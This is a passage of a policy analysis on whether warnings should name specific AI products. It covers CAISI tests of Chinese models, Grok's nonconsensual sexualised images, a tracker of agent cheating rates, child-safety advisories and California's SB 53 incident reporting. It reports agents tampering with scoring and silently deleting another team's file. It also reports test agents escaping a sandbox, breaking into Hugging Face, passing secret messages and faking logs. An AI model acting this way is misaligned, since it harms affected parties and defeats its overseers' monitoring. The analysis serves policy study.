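| Model and release | Report | Next model | Time current |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 30 September, after 40 days | V3.2-Exp, 29 September | None |
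| Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 12 December, after 36 days | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 46 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, late April 2026 | 1 May, after about a week | None by early July | At least 68 days |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 17 July, after 31 days | GLM-5.3, 14 August | 28 days |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 23 July, after 7 days | None named by 12 August, when the testers updated the report | At least 20 days |
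| GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | 17 September, after 34 days | None by 29 October | At least 42 days |

DeepSeek released an experimental successor to V3.1 the day before CAISI published its report, so the report never described the company's newest model. V4 Pro stayed current longer. CAISI still used it to represent DeepSeek in the assessment it finished on 8 July, and the retrained DeepSeek model mentioned in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) was V4 Flash, from the same family. CAISI (2026) had its GLM-5.2 results nine days before publishing them, a quarter of the time the report could have been current. The last row relies on AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), which still called GLM-5.3 its developer's flagship in late October.

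A company that downloaded R1-0528 keeps that model until somebody replaces it, so CAISI's findings remain true of its copy even after a successor appears. But readers may be misled if they apply the findings to the next version. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 much less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model, yet it scored two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 in the Japanese tests. It also beat Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 5.22. Anyone who relied on the July report in September would have underestimated the threat.

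Evaluations are most urgent just before a developer releases a model's weights, because the release can't be undone. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a preliminary test four days before that date. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best US models succeeded in six or seven. Because the test was done quickly, the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from one benchmark and was less certain than those for other models.

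CAISI was slower with GLM-5.3. Z.ai warned in its announcement that the model was unusually good at exploiting flaws, and the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its findings about three weeks after the weights came out, which was too late to influence the release but could still help defenders prepare.

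### Is it fair to name only Chinese models?

There are good reasons to name open-weight models individually. The maker can't fix copies that others have downloaded, so the people running them need to know about any problems. Those people can also switch to another model, whereas the banks OSFI supervises could not make attackers stop using Mythos. And models from the same country differ too much for a warning about the whole class to be accurate. DeepSeek R1-0528 and GLM-5.2, for example, differed in how vulnerable they were to hijacking.

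None of these reasons is specific to China. CAISI says it evaluates Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its wider mandate covers the capabilities of both US and "adversary" systems, but covers hidden backdoors and foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. The centre also has a stake in the outcome. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking competition with China and supporting the adoption of US AI among its focus areas.

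The scores can still be accurate. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to report that V4 Pro was cheap or that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. Any bias would be in the choice of which models get a report. Someone who reads only the titles will see a list of Chinese products and won't learn how a US model would have done on the same tests.

The clearest comparable reports on US models date from late 2024, when the centre, under its original name, and UK AISI published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's list of the centre's later publications includes reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models but no similar report devoted to a US model. UK AISI has continued to name US models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5.

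CAISI still tests US models, mostly in private. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reported that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests both before and after release. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed, within one business day, security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. This ordinary coordinated disclosure probably protected users better than a critical report would have. DeepSeek could not have fixed copies that users had already downloaded, which is a reason to treat hosted and open-weight models differently. By that reasoning, though, CAISI should also publish a report on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models.

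The reports on Chinese models include US models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available points on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. Mythos Preview, a US model that few people had access to, was therefore the most dangerous model in the table. The Kimi K3 report names the US models only in its charts and refers to them in the text as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

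UK AISI compared models by openness instead of nationality, measuring how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones and naming the models it used. It put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A bank could use these estimates to judge how soon attackers might get a given ability, and the method would apply equally to an open-weight model from California.

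Selective reports are also useful to competitors. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, which sells a rival product, quoted CAISI's finding on GLM-5.3. It reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of Anthropic's simulated tests and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The security firm Irregular separately found GLM-5.3 the strongest openly available model it had tested, with at least one success in 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios. Anthropic's account may well be accurate, but readers have no CAISI report on Claude to compare it with.

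### One name, three different risks

Several governments restricted DeepSeek over privacy or security concerns before CAISI tested it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, after DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. New downloads there stopped in February 2025 and resumed in April, after the company changed its practices. Also in February, Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, citing security risks that included exposure to a foreign government's demands for data.

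These decisions were about where data went and who could demand it, much like the German warning about Kaspersky. A more capable or better-behaved model would not have changed them. A hospital that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a computer with no internet connection sends no data to China.

Three US security agencies made a third accusation on 8 September 2026, naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation of US models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the United States, according to Reuters.

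| What "DeepSeek" refers to | Alleged risk | Who can act on it | Does running the model privately help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A set of model weights, such as R1-0528 | Hijacking and compliance with malicious requests | Companies that build products with it | No, unless they add their own safeguards |
| The app and website | Personal data reaching China | Users, employers and privacy regulators | Yes |
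| The company | Copying US models without permission | US developers, who can block suspicious accounts | No, because the copying happened during training |

Running DeepSeek's model on a private server can remove one of these risks and increase another, because the model no longer has whatever filters DeepSeek applies to its own service. A manager who has heard that DeepSeek is "banned" may confuse the risks and conclude that the model is unsafe on a private server, or that running it privately eliminates every risk.

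The accusation of distillation can also lead readers to misjudge a model's abilities. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House wrote that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they may appear to on selected benchmarks. The security post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputed this, reporting that GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, outperformed it on a private test of finding and exploiting real flaws. That is one test by one group, but a security team would be unwise to dismiss a model because it might be a copy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of two US models, yet they had also found it about as good as the leading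 ones.

### Did people stop using the models?

With its 2025 evaluation, CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January of that year. This rise came before the evaluation, so it doesn't measure how people responded to CAISI's findings. It does suggest that the app restrictions of early 2025 had not stopped developers worldwide from downloading the models, though the restrictions were mostly not meant to prevent this.

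Later figures are mixed. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had been downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. The model may simply have appealed to fewer people, and R1 had attracted worldwide news coverage that few later models could match, so the gap is not clear evidence of a delayed effect of the DeepSeek warning.

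CAISI reported that Z.ai's market value had grown from $7 billion at its stock market debut in January 2026 to $65 billion by 17 July, the day CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. The growth therefore shows only that the earlier reports on other Chinese companies did not put investors off. The technology outlet DIGIT attributed several price rises by Z.ai to growing adoption among businesses and public bodies. Many of those customers may be Chinese and would have had little reason to follow advice from Washington.

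Download counts are a poor measure of use because one company can download a model hundreds of times for automated tests, while another can download it once and serve a million people. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of a CAISI report. A researcher would need to compare similar models with and without a report, preferably among US buyers, who are the most likely to read it.

Some well-informed users have chosen the named models anyway. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Hugging Face, a US company, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that broke into its systems. CAISI had listed the model's tendency to help with exploits as a weakness in its safeguards, but defenders often need the same kind of help when they investigate an attack.

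## Grok's sexualised images: action against one product and rules for a class

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also runs inside his social network, X. In early 2026, strangers used it to alter photographs of women and children. The victims could not protect themselves by choosing another model, as a company can after reading CAISI's report on DeepSeek, so naming Grok in a warning could help them only if X, or someone with power over X, then acted.

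### What Grok produced, and how much

In late December 2025, X let users edit any posted picture with Grok. A user could reply to a woman's photo with a short request to undress her, and the Grok account would post the result in the same thread. Vergnolle (2026) recounts in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users also did this to pictures of children.

The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this estimate on a random sample of 20,000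 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in that period.

Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of children, but that figure is an estimate from 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group also didn't examine users' requests, so its figure of 3 million may include images of invented people and of adults who edited pictures of themselves. The New York Times's figure was lower, at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

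On 9 January X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. A few days later it said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's own website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, which had by then taken over xAI, put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

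### Measures against Grok and measures against a class

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines did so soon after. All three had restored access by early February, after the company promised better safeguards. A national block works quickly against a hosted service, but it does not protect people from images made abroad.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions three days later but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The investigation concerns X, because the Online Safety Act places duties on services where users share content with each other. Ofcom said in February that it could not use the Act to investigate images made with the standalone version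 of Grok, so the name "Grok" covered more than Ofcom could act on.

The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. X had filed three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The duty applied to a class of platforms, but X had decided which of its products to examine. The Commission can correct the omission of Grok with a case that names it.

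California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop producing such images. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a criminal investigation.

Other measures cover every product of a certain kind:

| Measure | Aimed at | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Grok | Lifted by early February |
| Ofcom investigation | X, over Grok | Latest update on 14 October |
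| European Commission case | X, over Grok | Undecided on 3 December |
| Rules on removal within 48 hours, US and UK | Platforms that host intimate images | Enacted |
| EU ban on "nudification" | AI systems that make such images | In force since 2 December, with guidelines still in draft |

On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology firms as a class that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It did not have to prove anything about a particular company first. Its investigation of X was by then eight months old, and Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on it in October.

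The EU ban, part of the AI Act, covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

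This wording is better than a ban on "nudification apps" would have been, because it depends on what a system produces and so can apply to a general chatbot, whatever its maker sells it for. The British government also confirmed plans in January to ban nudification tools, but Burton noted doubts in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* about whether multi-purpose systems like Grok would count. A ban limited to tools designed for undressing people would not cover Grok, much as the FDA's warning on weight-loss drugs did not cover Ozempic.

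The word "adequate" in the EU rule is difficult to apply. The provider of an image editor cannot tell whether the woman in a photo has agreed, so it has to guess which requests to refuse. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Companies have therefore had to comply without a final version.

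Enforcement looks even harder. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but many of these sites are small and operate from outside the EU.

### Did the hazard belong to Grok?

Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, predicted on 7 January that legal action against Musk would not stop the wider trend. Later evidence supports this. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to deepfake pornography. The count is broad, since only eight had altered images still online. Another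 22 appeared on "gateway" pages that put a politician's name and portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing tool. Fixing Grok completely would not have removed those pages.

Other large chatbots could also edit photos in this way. Wired reported in December 2025 that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT had both put clothed women into bikinis in response to basic prompts. But Reuters found a wide gap in safeguards when it compared chatbots a few weeks later. Its reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and colleagues, asked for sexualised versions, and in many cases said that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

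Wired and Reuters used different prompts, so their results don't conflict. They suggest that the ability was common and that Grok complied much more often than other products with the requests Reuters tried. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users.

The Grok account made the harm worse by publishing the pictures itself, often directly below the victim's own post, where her friends and employer could see them. Someone who misuses ChatGPT gets a picture in a private window and has to post it somewhere. A warning about "AI image editors" would not have covered this difference. But a regulator that acted only against X would have done nothing about the undressing sites. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that the first few pictures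 on these sites are free and that a user needs only an email address.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%: AI agents that cheat

Reuters relied on a few dozen requests. The security company Gray Swan has made a larger comparison of a different hazard, AI agents that cheat on their work. Regulators could copy the method of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, although the tracker is not an official warning.

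*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test in which Gray Swan runs each variant of 25 scenarios five times, across 11 simulated environments. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

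| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A class warning that "AI agents may cheat" would be accurate for all seven but would do little to help a company choose between them. If the company's tasks resembled Gray Swan's, it could expect about 8 cheats in 1,000 tasks from GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Naming the developer would not be enough either, because the cheating rates of Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

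Openness does not identify the worst models either. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot scored badly, but that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed, did worse. The headline of Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), however, said that open models fared worst.

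Small gaps in the table mean much less. If each scenario had four variants, a model would complete 500 runs, and the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% would be one or two runs. The scores also don't measure severity. The break-in at Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI agents were looking for the answers to a security test, matters more than many deleted files. A low average can't rule out another such break-in.

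Cheating is difficult to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both can miss cases. Efroni instead plants a known loophole in each task, so that a program can record whether the agent used it. NIST checked its cheating cases by hand and still cautioned that the figures were not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

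Results also depend on the type of task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time on the institute's hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's later figure of 0.8% may reflect real progress, but the two tests used different tasks, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure the improvement.

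An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A business that picks a model because it rarely cheats alone may therefore see more cheating than it expected when it runs the model in a large team.

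Once customers use such a ranking, developers have a reason to train for it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, but a developer could still build many similar scenarios and train its model to behave well in them. The model's score would then fall faster than its rate of cheating in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, similarly, met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. An agency that publishes rankings should therefore replace its scenarios regularly and check some scores against records of real work.

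### What could a parent act on?

Some warnings about chatbots and young people name a specific product, and others address a class of products. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published an advisory on AI companions in February 2025, and the American Psychological Association, a professional body, issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents that June. Both advisories addressed a class of products and gave parents advice, such as talking to children about how they use AI and explaining that a chatbot is not a friend.

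US authorities have more often named companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026.

The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. A companion app missing from the FTC's list was not necessarily safe either, though a parent could easily misread the list on both points.

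A state's complaint is more specific because it describes what a chatbot allegedly said to children and which features encouraged them to keep talking. But it presents one side of a dispute, and the product may change before a court decides. Character Technologies had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, two months before Kentucky sued. A parent who read about the suit needed to know whether that age limit worked, which was partly what was in dispute. The suits may help families more by making companies change, or by providing evidence for later claims, than by warning them.

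A parent can use the class advice right away, even without knowing which apps a child has. But it won't help them decide whether to delete Character.AI and allow ChatGPT. They need someone to test both with a teenager's account and report the date and version tested.

The non-profit Common Sense Media came close to this in April 2025. It tested Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, published its findings on each, and advised that nobody under 18 should use any AI companion. Parents could therefore apply the advice even if their child had moved to a companion app that Common Sense Media had not tested.

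## California's incident reports: withholding names to encourage disclosure

Outsiders can test a companion chatbot by opening a teenager's account, but when a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network, usually only the developer knows. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report the most serious of these incidents to the state and keeps the reports out of public view. The Legislature's stated reason for this secrecy was that the reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The more common argument for such secrecy is that companies report more when their reports won't lead to press coverage.

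### What a developer has to report

The duty to report applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
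- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

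The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The model's version isn't required, although Cal OES could ask for it. Members of the public can report incidents confidentially through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

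These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list doesn't include other developers, who might have the same problem. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed.

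Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report, and only the attorney general can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under that section.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

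### A break-in that fell below the threshold

OpenAI did not have to report the best-known AI incident of 2026, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safety filters to test how well they could hack, and the models got out through an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack, all within hours. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

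Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth category could plausibly have applied. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Later in August, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like subverting the developer's monitoring. The state could still argue that the episode did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but reasonable lawyers could disagree. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first judgment in private.

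The compute threshold also exempts some incidents from mandatory reporting. Anthropic says the threshold excludes most Claude models released in 2026, for which the law only encourages reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Pressure for change grew quickly after that. OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers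 to "dozens" of recent cases of models escaping test environments and exploiting flaws on outside platforms. The recommendations, which are not yet law, include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The two audit laws Newsom signed this year don't require any developer to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

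### Report, keep quiet or avoid finding out

A developer that notices something odd in its logs can investigate and report, investigate and keep quiet, or investigate so little that it never learns whether the incident was reportable. The third option exists because the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify critical incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. A developer with a vague framework could still investigate very little without violating it.

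In an example with invented figures, being publicly linked to an incident costs a developer $50 million in lost business and lawsuits. If the developer conceals the incident, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes it, in which case the developer loses the $50 million and pays a fine. If it barely investigates, the chance of exposure is only 6% because there is less evidence to leak, and it avoids the fine because it never "discovered" anything. However, the unrepaired fault costs it another $1 million on average. A confidential report costs it nothing unless its name leaks.

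| Rules and circumstances | Report | Keep quiet | Barely investigate | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State publishes names, $1 million fine | $50m | $5.1m | $4m | Barely investigate |
| State publishes names, $500 million fine | $50m | $55m | $4m | Barely investigate |
| State withholds names, 5% chance of a leak, $1 million fine | $2.5m | $5.1m | $4m | Report |
| The same, but a 30% chance of a leak | $15m | $5.1m | $4m | Barely investigate |
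| The same as the third row, but exposure is a fifth as likely | $2.5m | $1m | $1.6m | Keep quiet |

If the cost of being named is *N*, the fine is *F* and the chance of exposure is *d*, keeping quiet has an expected cost of *d*(*N* + *F*). Reporting costs *N* if names are published, so it is cheaper than keeping quiet only if *d* is greater than *N*/(*N* + *F*). If *N* is $50 million and the fine is $1 million, the developer would have to be about 98% sure of getting caught. New York's $3 million fine lowers that figure only to 94%. A huge fine would make concealment unattractive, but in the second row it leads the developer to avoid learning about incidents instead of reporting them.

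Secrecy helps in the third row, but it fails if names leak easily or if concealed incidents rarely come out. Employee disclosures are one of the main ways they come out, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees the law protects. The new protections cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers one by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Mandatory outside oversight, which the state now proposes, would raise the chance of exposure and make it harder for companies to avoid finding out about incidents.

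Real companies are less calculating than this, or have more to gain from candour. OpenAI was not legally required to disclose the Hugging Face attack but did so, though Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and might have traced its source. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. Yet in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a May attack on a German website that the company had not disclosed. OpenAI also limited what outside investigators could learn about the Hugging Face attack. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well it had responded.

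### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation is the standard example of withholding names to get more reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain a few weeks earlier after misunderstanding the same kind of approach instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

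The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports. Its staff remove the names of people and airlines before adding a report to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are not protected. NASA has since received more than two million reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and it sends out alerts about hazards it finds in them.

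NASA usually leaves in the aircraft type. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the Dallas Morning News searched the database and found several complaints about that model from US pilots. Some concerned the autopilot, which did not cause the crashes, so they were at best a loose warning. Still, anyone could look up the product without learning which airline or pilot had reported it. This is harder with AI because many airlines fly the 737 but only one company develops Claude, so publishing the model's name would identify the developer.

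Danish air traffic controllers used to avoid reporting their mistakes because they could be prosecuted and journalists could obtain the reports. A 2001 law made reports compulsory and confidential, and made it an offence to breach that confidentiality. It also protected controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

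That 65-fold increase is often quoted, but it mixes different kinds of event. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, roughly a threefold increase. That is still a large rise, and it probably reflects more reporting rather than more carelessness by controllers. But Denmark introduced secrecy, immunity and a duty to report together, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much secrecy contributed. SB 53 has the secrecy and the duty to report but not the immunity. If a developer's report reveals that the developer broke its own safety framework, nothing in the law stops the attorney general from seeking a fine.

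Aviation protects reports of near misses, but after an accident official investigators publicly name the airline and the aircraft. SB 53, by contrast, keeps reports confidential even when people have died, and it doesn't cover most near misses, including the one at Hugging Face.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery. A year later, the newspaper Newsday won a lawsuit that led to the publication of each surgeon's rate as well. The state adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Between 1989 and 1992, the adjusted death rate fell by 41%, which seemed to show that naming hospitals and surgeons worked.

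Part of the fall may have come from changes in how patients' illnesses were recorded. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995) that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Recording more illness raises the number of deaths the state expects, so a surgeon's adjusted result improves even if care stays the same. In Pennsylvania, which also published surgeons' results, 63% of heart surgeons surveyed said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients.

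David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) by comparing elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards, bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and outcomes got worse among the sicker ones. Eric Peterson and colleagues had reached a more favourable view in 1998. They found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationally, and that fewer New Yorkers were leaving the state for the operation.

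The two results conflict less than they seem to. A death rate after surgery leaves out anyone a surgeon has turned away. Dranove and colleagues followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so their method could detect harm to patients who were turned away. But the method assumes that other states are a fair comparison, which is always open to argument.

Naming would probably distort AI incident reports more than it distorted surgical records. A surgeon can't easily hide a death, and the hospital keeps its own files, but a developer decides which behaviour to monitor, how long to keep the logs and whether an episode counts as deception. Just as a surgeon might turn away a sick patient, a developer might skip the tests most likely to make a model misbehave, which are the tests everyone else most needs.

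### What the public loses

The surgeons' patients could read the results and choose, but a company that lets an AI agent run its servers wouldn't learn through SB 53 that the underlying model had recently deceived its developer, though it would want to know. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no similar public disclosure requirement for escaped models. Nobody else could have taken precautions until Hugging Face and OpenAI went public.

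An anonymised summary is also hard to check. If Cal OES reports that four models evaded monitoring in a year, researchers can't tell whether these were four failures of one product or the same weakness in four companies' products, which would need different remedies. They also can't repeat the test or compare the official account with other evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Total counts provide little such evidence, although officials who can read the full reports will learn more.

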